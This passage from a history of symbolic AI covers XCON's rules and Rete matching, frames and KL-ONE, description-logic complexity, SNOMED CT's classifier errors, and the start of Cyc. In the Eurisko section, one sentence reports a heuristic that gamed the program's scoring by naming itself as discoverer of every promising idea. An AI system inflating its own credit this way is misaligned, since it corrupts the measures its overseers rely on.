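McDermott wrote the first version of XCON in the rule language OPS4, and his group rewrote it in 1980 in OPS4's successor, OPS5. An OPS5 program has a set of rules and a working memory, which holds the current facts. The interpreter, OPS5's inference engine, repeatedly finds every rule whose conditions match facts in working memory, selects one, and carries out its actions, which usually change the facts.

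Three of McDermott's rules for power supplies show how this works. They are simplified here:

```
RULE A   IF    the current task is assigning power supplies
         AND   a module of any type is in the cabinet at position p
         AND   there is space for a power supply at position p
         AND   a power supply is available
         THEN  put the power supply in that space

RULE B   IF    the current task is assigning power supplies
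         AND   a unibus adaptor is in the cabinet at position p
         AND   there is space for a power supply at position p
         AND   a power supply is available
         AND   no H7101 regulator is available
         THEN  add an H7101 regulator to the order

RULE C   IF    the current task is assigning power supplies
         AND   a unibus adaptor is in the cabinet at position p
         AND   there is space for a power supply at position p
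         AND   a power supply is available
         AND   an H7101 regulator is available
         THEN  put the power supply and the regulator in the cabinet
```

Suppose working memory contains four facts, numbered in order of arrival:

```
1   the current task is assigning power supplies
2   a unibus adaptor is in the cabinet at position 3
3   there is space for a power supply at position 3
4   a power supply is available
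```

In the first cycle, Rule A matches because a unibus adaptor is a type of module, and Rule B matches because there is no regulator. Rule C doesn't match. OPS5 chooses among matching rules by a fixed procedure. It ignores any rule that has already fired on the same facts, then prefers the match that uses the most recent facts, then the rule with the most detailed conditions. If rules are still tied, it picks one arbitrarily. Rules A and B match the same four facts, so they tie on recency, but Rule B has more detailed conditions and wins. It adds a regulator to the order as fact 5.

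In the second cycle, Rule B no longer matches, because a regulator is now available. Rules A and C both match. Rule C uses the same four facts as Rule A plus the new one, so OPS5 selects Rule C, which puts the power supply and regulator into the cabinet. In the third cycle, the power supply and the space are no longer free, so none of the three rules matches. A general rule, whose only condition is that this task is the current one, then fires and closes the task.

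Here, unlike in the penguin example in the first section, the special case takes priority over the general one regardless of where the two appear in the program. XCON depended heavily on this preference. A typical task had a few rules for ordinary situations, some that added missing parts, and some for exceptions. The exception rules fired before the ordinary ones, and often instead of them. The 1980 version divided the work into 84 such tasks with about eight rules each.

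### Rete: matching only what has changed

The matching step could easily have made the program too slow. The 1980 version had 772 rules with a little over six conditions each, or about 4,800 in total. If working memory held 300 facts (an assumed figure), comparing every condition with every fact would take about 1.45 million comparisons per cycle. In a shorter paper also titled *R1*, McDermott (1980) reported that an average order took 1,056 cycles.

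Nearly all of that work would be repetition, because the average rule made only about three changes to the facts. Charles Forgy, who designed the OPS languages at Carnegie Mellon, developed an algorithm called Rete to avoid this repetition. Rete stores the matches it has found and updates them when a fact changes, instead of searching for all of them again in every cycle.

Before the program runs, Rete compiles the conditions of all the rules into a network. The first layer tests single facts, for example whether a fact describes a power supply and whether that power supply is available. The network stores a list of the facts that pass each test. The next layers combine consistent facts from these lists, such as an adaptor at position 3 and a space at position 3, and store the combinations as partial matches. A rule is ready to fire when a combination satisfies all its conditions.

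In the example, Rules B and C have the same first four conditions, so the network can combine the four facts once and store the result for both. When the regulator is added as fact 5, Rete passes only that fact through the tests that concern regulators, without checking the adaptor, the space or the power supply again. This completes the stored partial match for Rule C and cancels the match for Rule B. When a rule removes a fact, the network deletes the partial matches that depended on it.

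If each of the three changes in a cycle had to be checked against all 4,800 conditions, there would be about 14,500 comparisons, a hundredth of the number above. Sharing tests between rules reduces this further. However, the method needs memory to store the partial matches, and it saves little work if a rule changes most of the facts at once.

XCON's time per cycle was almost independent of the number of rules and facts, which the system needed because its rule base would grow more than tenfold. A cycle averaged about 150 milliseconds, so 1,056 cycles come to roughly the two and a half minutes of computing time that McDermott reported per order.

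### From prototype to factory

In *The Formative Years*, McDermott writes that the DEC manager responsible for the configuration problem was not convinced enough to pay for the work, so McDermott offered to build a prototype first. It had about 250 rules, took three months of one person's time, and could configure simple orders. After seeing it in April 1979, DEC agreed to support a version that would get at least 75 per cent of orders right by the end of September.

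McDermott guessed that the prototype had half the knowledge it needed, but it had about a third of the roughly 750 rules in the September version. The experts could describe the overall course of the job well, but they remembered exceptions only when they saw the program get one wrong. Handling special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task.

In the autumn of 1979, six experts examined XCON's output for 50 recent orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. At least 38 of the 50 configurations, or 76 per cent, were therefore right, which just meets the target. However, the team corrected the rules after every ten orders, so this was not a test of one fixed program. Unlike the MYCIN evaluators, the experts did not grade human work alongside the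 program's.

Once XCON was in regular use, the plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders between May and December 1980, though people at DEC had expected at least 90 per cent to be correct. The reports fell about evenly into five groups: errors in the component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the data typed in, and cases where XCON was right and the person reporting the problem was confused. On these figures, XCON's rules or component descriptions were at fault in roughly a quarter of orders.

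One complaint was about how XCON handled incomplete orders, not about its accuracy. XCON added the missing parts, as its designers intended. But the plant's practice was to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest, so the technicians couldn't use a diagram that included extra parts. The team changed the program to configure incomplete orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that needed them.

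Unlike MYCIN, XCON nevertheless became part of daily work. Each order already contained the information the program needed, so nobody had to answer 50 questions. XCON's diagrams went to technicians who already needed diagrams. At the first plant, the technical editor who had configured these machines became the program's supervisor and checked its output. Mistakes showed up quickly because someone had to build the machine.

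### Growth, accuracy and savings

McDermott's papers give the size of the rule base up to 1980. The 1982 and 1983 figures come from *R1 Revisited*, a 1984 paper by Judith Bachant of DEC and McDermott that KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune* summarizes. Later figures come from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) and *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (Barker, O'Connor and colleagues, 1989).

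| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | After the rewrite in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of DEC's US assembly plants |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | More computer models |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | All DEC systems that sold in volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Successor under construction |
| 1989 | 10,129 | One of several configuration systems |

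By 1986 the program had processed about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. It had reached that level through six years of corrections from the factories.

One estimate is that XCON alone saved DEC $25 million a year in the mid-1980s by reducing the free parts given to customers whose machines had arrived with errors, speeding up assembly and making customers more satisfied. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* gives a higher figure, more than $40 million a year, for XCON together with a related system. That system was probably XSEL, which helped sales staff choose components and then passed the order to XCON. The two figures don't conflict, but neither is audited. The higher one is DEC's own, and the lower one includes a value for customer satisfaction, which is hard to measure.

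### Why the rules became hard to change

About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year, according to Soloway and colleagues. That is around 12 rules every working day. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed annually. DEC kept releasing new products and the rules had to describe its current ones, so most of the changes can't have been repairs of old mistakes. By 1984 wrong or missing rules had become rare, but missing component descriptions and product changes still caused problems.

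Rule-based programs were supposed to make such changes easy, and early on this was true of XCON. The team added the two-pass treatment of incomplete orders and a way to account for individual customers' requirements with almost no changes to the existing rules.

But whether a rule fires depends on which other rules match at the same time. Suppose DEC introduced a low-power unibus adaptor that needed no regulator, and a programmer added a rule to install its power supply without one. If the order included an H7101 regulator for some other module, Rule C would match every fact the new rule matched, plus the regulator, so OPS5 would choose Rule C. Rule C would use up the regulator, and the new rule would never fire. To avoid this, the programmer would need to know that Rule C existed and add "and the adaptor is not low-power" to it.

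Real rules accumulated such exceptions. One later XCON rule, which the University of Auckland reproduces in English, determines whether a disk can go in a cabinet. Its second condition is that the computer is not one of five named VAX models. Someone had to check whether the list was still right each time DEC launched another model.

Rules also depended on one another because tasks had to be done in a certain order. A rule for placing boards relied on earlier tasks to record the cabinet space, but the rule did not state this dependency. One person could remember such dependencies when there were 250 rules, but nobody could when there were 6,200 rules and a team of programmers.

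The 1980 rewrite had already shown how XCON's rules became tangled. McDermott's group found duplicated rules, clusters that one general rule could replace, and simple tasks done in complicated ways. They reduced 750 rules to about 500, even after adding new abilities. McDermott concluded that a team had to build such a program piece by piece, because experts could only supply their knowledge that way, but that this would leave the program convoluted and harder to understand. He expected XCON to need rewriting again.

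The second rewrite used a new language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). In OPS5, a rule's purpose was only implicit in its conditions, and programmers controlled the order of events by adding conditions until OPS5 selected the right rule. RIME required them to state which part of the job a rule belonged to and what role it played there: proposing possible next steps, eliminating the worse ones, choosing one, carrying it out, or checking whether the job was finished. Conflicts between rules then became explicit choices between proposals. To find what else might compete with a new rule, a programmer could look at the other proposals for the same part of the job.

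Clancey had done something similar for MYCIN when he separated its diagnostic strategy from its medical facts. Soloway and colleagues wrote that XCON's performance was still satisfactory in 1987. DEC built the successor because XCON was hard to change. RIME could make each change safer, but it couldn't reduce the number of changes, which depended on how often DEC altered its products.

### What it cost to keep the rules true

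The first usable version of XCON took less than one person-year to build, but keeping it correct took far more. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and reported that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over the program. DEC later set up a training course for maintenance staff, with 14 weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

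The first maintenance group, in 1980, had 12 people. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. These staff did not work only on XCON, so the figure overstates what XCON needed. If each person cost $100,000 a year including overheads (an assumed figure), the total would be about $6 million, roughly a seventh of the $40 million that DEC said it was saving. The staff had grown about fivefold since 1980, while XCON's rules alone had grown twelvefold.

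For DEC, then, maintenance was expensive but clearly worth paying for. It would have been harder to justify at a smaller firm, because the savings grew with the number of orders, while the number of rules depended on the variety of products and how often they changed. A company with DEC's range and a tenth of its sales would have saved about a tenth as much and needed nearly as many people to maintain the rules.

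## From Minsky's frames to KL-ONE and SNOMED CT

XCON's assumptions about cabinets were scattered among its rules for power supplies, circuit boards and disks, so a programmer had to search the rules to find them all. Frames, an idea older than XCON, keep the knowledge about one kind of thing together. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) complained that theories in AI and psychology broke knowledge into pieces "too minute, local, and unstructured" to explain how quickly people make sense of everyday situations. He suggested that people remember many frames for typical situations, pick one that seems to fit, and adjust its details.

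Over the next three decades, other researchers turned this loose idea into a branch of logic, but gave up part of it. One descendant, SNOMED CT, is a dictionary of medical concepts that hospitals use every day to record diagnoses and treatments.

### A room and a birthday party

In Minsky's scheme, the top of a frame holds what is always true of the situation, and the slots are below it. A slot usually has a default value, and it can also set a condition on what may fill it, such as "must be a person".

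Someone about to open a door normally expects a room, so a frame for a box-shaped room is ready before the door opens. It has slots for the walls, floor and ceiling, and advice on how to fill them. The line where the far wall meets the floor should be horizontal and below eye level, so it is an easy landmark to look for first. If the viewer can't find it, either something large is in the way or the room is unusual, and another frame may fit better. The frame also helps the viewer work out where objects are. A shape in the middle of the view could hang on the far wall or stand on the floor, but a clock probably hangs on the wall and a person almost certainly stands on the floor.

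A room looks different from each position, so Minsky proposed a system of linked frames, one for each viewpoint, that share their slots. When the viewer steps to the right, the system switches to a neighbouring frame. Information about the left wall stays in its slot even when that wall is out of sight. A second set of links joins similar frames, so that when one frame doesn't fit the scene, the system can find a likely replacement.

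His other main example was a child's birthday party. In simplified form:

```
BIRTHDAY PARTY   kind of: party
  clothes        best clothes (default)
  games          hide and seek (default)
  food           cake with candles, ice cream (default)
  time           takes the place of lunch (default)
  present        no default; the host must like it
```

Minsky used this frame to explain a story from Eugene Charniak's 1972 thesis on how children understand what they read. Jane is invited to Jack's party. She wonders if he would like a kite, goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Young readers understand that Jane wants to buy the kite as a present and has no money, although the story mentions neither a present nor money. Minsky explained this by treating the slots of a frame as questions. An invitation raises the questions of what the host would like, which the kite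 answers, and where to get the money, which leads to the piggy bank. The present slot has no default, so the reader attends to it straight away.

Minsky admitted that he often described structures without the processes that would use them. He also doubted whether life is regular enough for anyone to prepare all the right questions in advance.

Programmers soon built frame languages, including FRL at MIT and KRL at Xerox. These languages implemented Minsky's advice on using a frame with attached procedures, which are small programs that run when another program reads or fills a slot. For example, a procedure attached to the candles slot of a party cake could work out the host's age when someone asks how many to buy. A procedure can calculate anything, but other programs cannot inspect it to see what it implies, as they can with a stored fact.

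### Frames as logic in another notation

Minsky thought traditional logic was badly suited to realistic problems, because people start with rough guesses and improve them. Patrick Hayes, a British researcher who favoured logic, argued in reply in "The Logic of Frames" (1979) that most of a frame language is just a different notation for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some".

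In this translation a frame becomes a class and a slot becomes a relation between two things. If every party has a host who is a person, a logician writes

∀x (Party(x) → ∃y (host(x, y) ∧ Person(y)))

which reads "for every x, if x is a party, then there is some y such that y is the host of x and y is a person". Inheritance needs only one more formula, ∀x (BirthdayParty(x) → Party(x)), from which it follows that every birthday party has a host.

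The translation also shows that a frame can be interpreted in two ways. If the implication holds in only one direction, a party must have a host, but an event with a host might instead be a dinner or a wedding. If it holds in both directions, anything that fills the slots properly is a party, so a program can recognise one by deduction. The frame looks the same on paper in both cases, so two programs could interpret it differently.

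Hayes allowed that frames might still be a good way to organise a computer's memory. This concession leaves much of Minsky's argument intact. Minsky wanted to explain how people find relevant knowledge so quickly, and a formula's meaning does not depend on how long a program takes to find it.

Defaults did not translate into first-order logic, where a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. With defaults, learning that Pip the bird is a penguin removes the conclusion that Pip can fly. Hayes argued that a default refers to the program's own knowledge, as in "Pip can fly unless the program has information to the contrary." Israel and Brachman, in *Distinctions and Confusions*, also identified prototypes as the feature of frames that resists simple translation.

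In 1980 Raymond Reiter, a logician in Canada, introduced a formal logic for defaults. A default in his system has three parts: a condition (x is a bird), a consistency check (nothing known contradicts that x can fly), and a conclusion (x can fly). The consistency check is hard to compute because the program has to establish that the contrary doesn't follow from what it has stored, and no procedure can always settle that for first-order logic. Defaults can also conflict. In a well-known example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic then allows two sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not, and gives no basis for choosing between them.

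Minsky had noticed a related error. People infer from "most A's are B's" and "most B's are C's" that "most A's are C's", and a program that slots frames into one another would do the same. For example, all penguins are birds and most birds fly, but penguins do not fly.

### What "is a" meant

Semantic networks, close relatives of frames, store knowledge as nodes joined by labelled links. In 1975 William Woods, a researcher at Bolt Beranek and Newman, complained that the networks' designers rarely explained what the links meant. Suppose a node has one link to TELEPHONE and another to BLACK. The node might represent only the idea of a black telephone, not a fact about the world. Or it might mean that telephones are black, but then it is unclear whether that applies to all telephones or only some.

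The link that caused the most trouble was "is a". Ronald Brachman, who wrote his dissertation on such networks, catalogued its common meanings in *What is-a is and isn't* in 1983. He suggested breaking the link into its separate components and building new languages from those. Four of the meanings look like this:

| Statement | What "is a" means |
|---|---|
| Pip is a penguin | One individual belongs to a class |
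| A penguin is a bird | Every member of one class belongs to another |
| A triangle is a polygon with three sides | Anything that fits the description counts as a triangle, and nothing else does |
| A bird is a flying animal | Typical members have this property |

A program that treats all four alike makes mistakes, such as concluding that Pip is a species because Pip is an emperor penguin and the emperor penguin is a species.

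The most damaging confusion was between the last two rows, a definition and a typical property. Many frame systems let any lower frame cancel anything it inherited, so they could describe a three-legged elephant as an elephant with the usual four legs overruled. Brachman and Schmolze (1985), in *An Overview of the KL-ONE Knowledge Representation System*, point out that if a three-legged elephant is a four-legged elephant with the number of legs cancelled, then a four-legged elephant is equally a three-legged elephant with the number cancelled, and either can sit above the other in the hierarchy. When every property can be cancelled, a frame's contents no longer determine what belongs under it, and a person has to place each frame by hand.

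### KL-ONE: definitions that a program can use

KL-ONE, which grew out of Brachman's dissertation, first ran in 1977 at Bolt Beranek and Newman. Its frames are called concepts and its slots are called roles. A role can restrict the type of its fillers and their number. The language keeps a role apart from whatever currently fills it, because "the alligator's tail lay on the ground" is about a piece of flesh, while "the alligator's tail will grow back" is about whatever will next play that part. (Researchers now look for a similar separation of role and filler inside neural networks.)

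KL-ONE's main contribution was to make authors declare which concepts they had fully defined. Brachman and Schmolze illustrate this with geometry. POLYGON is a primitive concept. The author records that a polygon has at least three sides, all of them line segments, but doesn't claim that these conditions are sufficient, since three line segments that don't close up are not a polygon. TRIANGLE is defined as a polygon with exactly three sides, so a program can automatically classify any three-sided polygon as a triangle. Most everyday categories, such as cats and lemons, have to stay primitive because nobody can define them completely.

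KL-ONE did not let a concept cancel a property it inherited. Every property of a concept held for all its instances and was inherited by all the concepts below it. Brachman and Schmolze wanted to state typical properties outside the hierarchy, in separate rules modelled on Reiter's: assume that an elephant is a four-legged mammal unless there is information to the contrary. They had not yet implemented such rules when they wrote.

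In return, a program called the classifier could work out where a new concept belonged. Their running example is electronic mail:

```
MESSAGE             primitive   has one or more senders and recipients, all persons
PRIVATE-MESSAGE     defined     a MESSAGE that has a single recipient
STARFLEET-MESSAGE   defined     a MESSAGE that only Starfleet commanders send
X                   defined     a MESSAGE that only Starfleet commanders send
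                                and that has a single recipient
```

An author who adds X mentions only MESSAGE. The classifier compares the definitions and places X under both PRIVATE-MESSAGE and STARFLEET-MESSAGE. A program can use the same step to search, by turning the query into a concept, classifying it, and finding the matching descriptions below it.

The classifier did not use the concepts' names, so renaming STARFLEET-MESSAGE to Q17 would not change where it placed the concept. A reader who sees the original name in a diagram easily assumes that the program understands more than the definition contains.

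KL-ONE also separated forming a description from making a claim. "A man from Betelgeuse" describes someone without implying that he exists. A successor, KRYPTON (Brachman, Fikes and Levesque, 1983), had one part for terms and another for statements that use those terms. Later systems kept the division.

### One subsumption by hand

Subsumption, the relation in which one concept includes another, is the question that the classifier keeps asking. Suppose a knowledge base contains the fact that doctors are persons, and someone defines two concepts. The sign ∃ means "has at least one", so ∃child.Doctor describes anyone with at least one child who is a doctor:

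```
Doctor  ⊑  Person
A       ≡  Woman ⊓ ∃child.Doctor     (a woman with a child who is a doctor)
B       ≡  Woman ⊓ ∃child.Person     (a woman with a child who is a person)
```

To show that B subsumes A, let Ann be any member of A. By the definition of A, Ann is a woman with a child, say Ben, who is a doctor. Doctors are persons, so Ben is a person. Ann is therefore a woman with a child who is a person, which is the definition of B. The argument uses only Ann's membership of A, so it holds for every member of A in any possible state of the world.

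The reverse does not hold. For example, if Cath's only child is a teacher and not a doctor, Cath belongs to B but not to A.

Changing "a child" to "all children" changes the result. A woman whose children are all doctors need not fall under B, because a woman with no children trivially fits that description. People easily miss such cases, which is a good reason to have a program check for them.

### A small addition and a large cost

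A classifier has to run many subsumption tests while the rest of a system waits. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque (1984) asked how the computation these tests require depends on what the language can express.

They began with a language that has three ways to build descriptions. AND joins descriptions, ALL restricts every filler of a role ("all children are doctors"), and SOME requires at least one filler ("has some child"), with no condition on what that filler is. They gave a simple method for comparing two descriptions and proved it correct. The method removes nested ANDs, merges the ALL restrictions for each role, then checks that every component of the more general description has a match in the more specific one. Its running time grows with the square of the length of the descriptions.

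They then added one construct, RESTR, which restricts a role by the type of its filler. A son, for instance, is a child who is male. The addition looks harmless, but it defeats the component-by-component check. Consider two descriptions, which are not from the paper but use only its constructs:

```
C   a person all of whose children who have a cat are doctors,
    and all of whose children whose cats are all striped are doctors

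D   a person all of whose children are doctors
```

D subsumes C. If a child of someone in C has a cat, the first condition makes the child a doctor. If the child has no cat, all of the child's cats are trivially striped, so the second condition applies. Neither condition is enough alone, so the program has to consider the two cases separately, even though the language has no word for "or" or "not".

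Every further pair of conditions of this kind can double the number of cases, so thirty pairs can give 2³⁰, or more than a billion. Brachman and Levesque's proof uses the same method to translate formulas of propositional logic into descriptions. Deciding subsumption in the larger language is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether one formula implies another, and every known method for that takes exponential time in the worst case. They called this a "computational cliff". It was also hard to guess which additions would make subsumption intractable. It stayed tractable when the small language gained both number restrictions and chains of roles, which together allow descriptions such as "a person with at least two grandchildren".

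Nebel (1988) showed that KANDOR, which people had believed to be both fast and complete, had the same problem, and concluded that the problem affects any nontrivial description language. In 1990 he showed that AND and ALL alone cause it once definitions can refer to one another. If each definition mentions the previous one twice, writing out the twentieth in full takes about half a million copies of the first.

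The problem was worse in KL-ONE itself. It had a construct called the role value map, which states that two chains of roles have the same fillers. Brachman and Schmolze used it to define an important message as a private one whose sender is the immediate supervisor of its recipient. *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable* (Schmidt-Schauß, 1988) proved that, for a language with such maps and a few of KL-ONE's other constructs, no algorithm for subsumption always stops with the right answer. Roughly, a chain of roles behaves like a string of letters, and an equation between chains behaves like a rule for rewriting one string as another. Mathematicians had known since 1947 that no general method can decide whether such rules will turn one string into another.

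KL-ONE's designers already knew that their classifier missed some subsumptions, and reported that the gaps had caused no problems in practice. The proof showed that closing those gaps would require either weakening the language or accepting a classifier that might run forever.

The designers of later systems disagreed about what to do. Some cut the language down. CLASSIC, described in *Living with CLASSIC* (Brachman, McGuinness and colleagues, 1991), kept KL-ONE's approach with fewer constructs, and AT&T used it to configure telephone equipment, a job much like XCON's. *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (Doyle and Patil, 1991) objected that such cuts leave a supposedly general system unable to define many of the concepts people need. It also argued that worst-case time was the wrong measure, since a system that answers most useful questions quickly and fails on contrived ones may serve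 its users better. Cyc, a project to write down common sense, also kept a rich language with defaults and did not guarantee finding every conclusion.

### Description logics, ontologies and OWL

Researchers in the KL-ONE tradition began to call their languages description logics. They treated each language as a precise fragment of logic and studied how hard subsumption is to compute with each set of constructs.

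Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka (1991) studied a language with full negation, which lets a program test subsumption by searching for a contradiction. B subsumes A exactly when nothing can be in A and outside B. For the two concepts above, the program tries to describe a woman who has a doctor child and no child who is a person. The doctor child has to be a person, so the attempt fails and the subsumption holds. When such an attempt succeeds, the program has built a counterexample like Cath. The worst cases still take exponential time, but in the late 1990s Ian Horrocks's program FaCT classified a large medical ontology quickly with shortcuts that avoid most of the case-splitting. For realistic definitions, then, Doyle and Patil were at least partly right about worst cases.

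KL-ONE's concepts normally served a single program, but researchers were beginning to write such definitions for several programs to share. In 1993 Tom Gruber, then at Stanford, defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is the set of things and relations that a group has agreed to recognise for some purpose. Gruber's system Ontolingua held definitions in a common format and translated them into the languages of different knowledge-based systems. Two programs that follow the same ontology can exchange statements about "orders" or "patients" with the same meaning, even if they reason in different ways.

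In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the web's technical standards, adopted the Web Ontology Language (OWL) as a shared language for definitions. It adopted a revision, OWL 2, in 2009. Both are based on description logics. Neither has defaults or KL-ONE's general role value maps, but OWL 2 allows a limited form of these maps, in which a chain of roles implies a single role, as in "the brother of a parent is an uncle".

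OWL also treats missing information as unknown. If an ontology records one child for Ann, a program cannot conclude that she has only one. Most databases assume that anything not recorded is false, so OWL's approach regularly surprises people who are used to databases.

Reasoning in full OWL 2 can be extremely slow in the worst case, so the standard also defines three restricted versions. One of them, OWL 2 EL, suits very large collections of fairly simple definitions, such as one that already existed in medicine.

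### SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT gives each clinical idea a code, so that different hospitals record "heart attack" or "removal of the appendix" in the same way. It came from a merger between a terminology of the College of American Pathologists and one that Britain's National Health Service used, and first appeared in 2002. Since 2007 an international non-profit body, now called SNOMED International, has owned and maintained it on behalf of its member countries, of which there are about fifty. The international edition has had more than 350,000 active concepts since about 2020 and now comes out monthly. National bodies add their own extensions. (The Gene Ontology, with which biologists describe what genes do, is a smaller collection of about 40,000 terms that stays within a similar logic.)

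A few definitions, much simplified, show how it works:

```
BacterialMeningitis  ≡  Meningitis ⊓ ∃cause.Bacterium
EColiMeningitis      ≡  Meningitis ⊓ ∃cause.EColi
EColi                ⊑  Bacterium
```

The pattern is the same as in the example of the woman with a doctor child. From these lines a classifier deduces that E. coli meningitis is a bacterial meningitis, so a search for patients with bacterial meningitis will also find those whose records contain only the more specific code. MYCIN could not have done this, because its knowledge base did not include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium.

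The logic behind SNOMED CT is EL, whose core has "and" and "has at least one" but no "not", "or" or "all". In 2003 Franz Baader, a German logician, showed that subsumption in EL stays tractable even when definitions refer to one another, a case in which it is intractable for the logic with "and" and "all". In 2005 he and two colleagues extended the result to a richer version of EL, and showed that adding "or" or "all" makes subsumption take exponential time in the worst case.

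The method can be followed on the earlier example. The program first breaks definitions into small statements and gives a temporary name, T, to anything with a child who is a person:

```
1   A  ⊑  Woman                   given
2   A  ⊑  ∃child.Doctor           given
3   Doctor  ⊑  Person             given
4   ∃child.Person  ⊑  T           given (T is a temporary name)
5   Woman ⊓ T  ⊑  B               given
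6   A  ⊑  T                       from 2, 3 and 4
7   A  ⊑  B                       from 1, 6 and 5
```

The algorithm applies a few fixed rules until they yield nothing new. Every statement it derives has the form "A is a B" or "A has some B in role r", where A and B are existing names. With n names and m roles there can be at most n² + mn² such statements, so the process ends in polynomial time. For 350,000 names, n² is about 122 billion, but only a tiny fraction of the possible statements are true. In 2006 CEL, a program from Baader's group, took about half an hour to classify SNOMED CT. By the early 2010s ELK, which spreads the work over several processors, took a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

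An editor can therefore change a definition, reclassify the whole terminology and look at what moved. XCON's maintainers had no comparable check.

### Errors that the classifier cannot see

Classification shows what the definitions imply, including the absurd parts. In 2008 Baader and Boontawee Suntisrivaraporn examined why SNOMED CT placed amputation of a finger under amputation of a hand. Simplified, the cause was this:

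```
FingerStructure     ⊑  HandStructure
AmputationOfHand    ≡  ∃method.Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure
AmputationOfFinger  ≡  ∃method.Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure
```

In SNOMED CT, "hand structure" means the hand or any part of it. This works for infections, since an infected finger is an infection of the hand. The definition of hand amputation should have used a different concept, the entire hand. Because it used "hand structure", the classifier validly deduced that amputating a finger is amputating the hand. This caused no contradiction, so the classifier reported no error, and somebody with medical knowledge had to notice the mistake. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn developed a method that traces an unwanted conclusion back to the statements behind it, in this case six out of several hundred thousand.

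In their 2011 paper "Getting the Foot out of the Pelvis", Alan Rector, a specialist in medical computing at Manchester, and two colleagues reported similar faults. Mistakes in the anatomy had placed some foot disorders under disorders of the pelvis. An error high in the hierarchy spreads to everything below it, so a search for pelvic disease could return patients with foot disorders.

Other faults come from the restricted logic. SNOMED CT records that a patient does not have a symptom by pairing the symptom with the value "known absent":

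```
NoPain      ≡  ∃finding.Pain      ⊓  ∃context.KnownAbsent
NoHeadache  ≡  ∃finding.Headache  ⊓  ∃context.KnownAbsent
```

Headache is a kind of pain, so the classifier puts "no headache" under "no pain". The order should be reversed, because a patient with no pain has no headache, but a patient with no headache may have pain elsewhere. The classifier treats "known absent" like any other value, and EL has no "not" to express its meaning. Software that searches for absent findings therefore has to follow the hierarchy in the opposite direction.

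Many concepts are also primitive, for the same reason as KL-ONE's polygons. The classifier can never infer that something belongs under a primitive concept, so an editor has to state it, and editors sometimes forget.

### Why it lasted

SNOMED CT is much larger than XCON was and contains many mistakes, yet it has been in use for over two decades. One reason is that it only names and groups conditions. Doctors still make the diagnoses and choose the treatments, so a misplaced concept usually leads to a faulty search rather than a wrong prescription. Mistakes are riskier in software that relies on the hierarchy to warn of drug allergies.

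The medical knowledge also changes slowly. DEC's products changed so often that about half of XCON's rules needed revision every year, whereas human anatomy stays the same. New drugs, organisms and procedures mostly add concepts without changing the old definitions.

SNOMED CT's member countries share the cost of maintaining it, and keeping a concept correct costs about the same whether ten hospitals use it or ten thousand. XCON's maintenance, by contrast, paid for itself only because one company had enough orders.

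Governments also required SNOMED CT. American rules made it the standard for problem lists in certified record systems in the 2010s, and England's health service began moving general practices to it in 2018. Once records contain its codes, a hospital that switches to another terminology has to convert years of patient histories.

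## Cyc: writing down common sense

Cyc is a knowledge base of everyday common sense, and its name comes from the middle of "encyclopedia". Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist from Stanford, started the project in Austin, Texas, in 1984 and led it until he died in 2023. He wanted Cyc to hold whatever an adult takes for granted, such as that nobody can be in two places at once, and to use a language that could express almost anything people say. SNOMED CT, by contrast, covers one subject in a deliberately weak logic.

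### Two programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat's reasons came from two of his earlier programs. AM, his doctoral project of 1976, explored mathematics with no set problem to solve. It started with about 100 simple concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting ideas. One was to look for a more general version of any concept with very few examples. AM scored its possible tasks and always worked on the most promising. The ideas it reached included the natural numbers and the prime numbers, according to *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 history of the project, though Lenat had to recognise and name them.

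AM then stopped making interesting discoveries. Each discovery had drawn on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic had contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so the program made roughly as many discoveries as it had heuristics.

Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent heuristics. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the space-war game Traveller. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. It won, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat claimed 60 per cent of the credit because he had removed bad heuristics every morning. One heuristic had earned nearly the top score by listing itself as a discoverer of every promising idea. Like its predecessor, Eurisko eventually stopped producing new ideas.

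Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that the limit was a lack of "consensus reality", the mass of ordinary knowledge that people share, rather than computing time, as they had expected. A learner attaches new ideas to old ones, so a program that knows little learns slowly.

Lenat and John Seely Brown gave another possible explanation in 1984. AM wrote its concepts as short Lisp programs, and a small change to a mathematical function written this way often gives another sensible function, while a small change to a heuristic usually gives nonsense. Eurisko had a new language designed to fix this and still ran out of new discoveries, which counts in favour of Lenat's diagnosis. But he did not publish either program's code, so other researchers could not test the diagnosis.

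Lenat saw the same limit elsewhere. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI was "hitting the same brick wall". An expert system for skin diseases might decide that a rusty car had measles. A person in an unfamiliar situation falls back on general knowledge or on an analogy with a distant subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this idea the Breadth Hypothesis and acknowledged having less evidence for it than for Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle.

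### The plan

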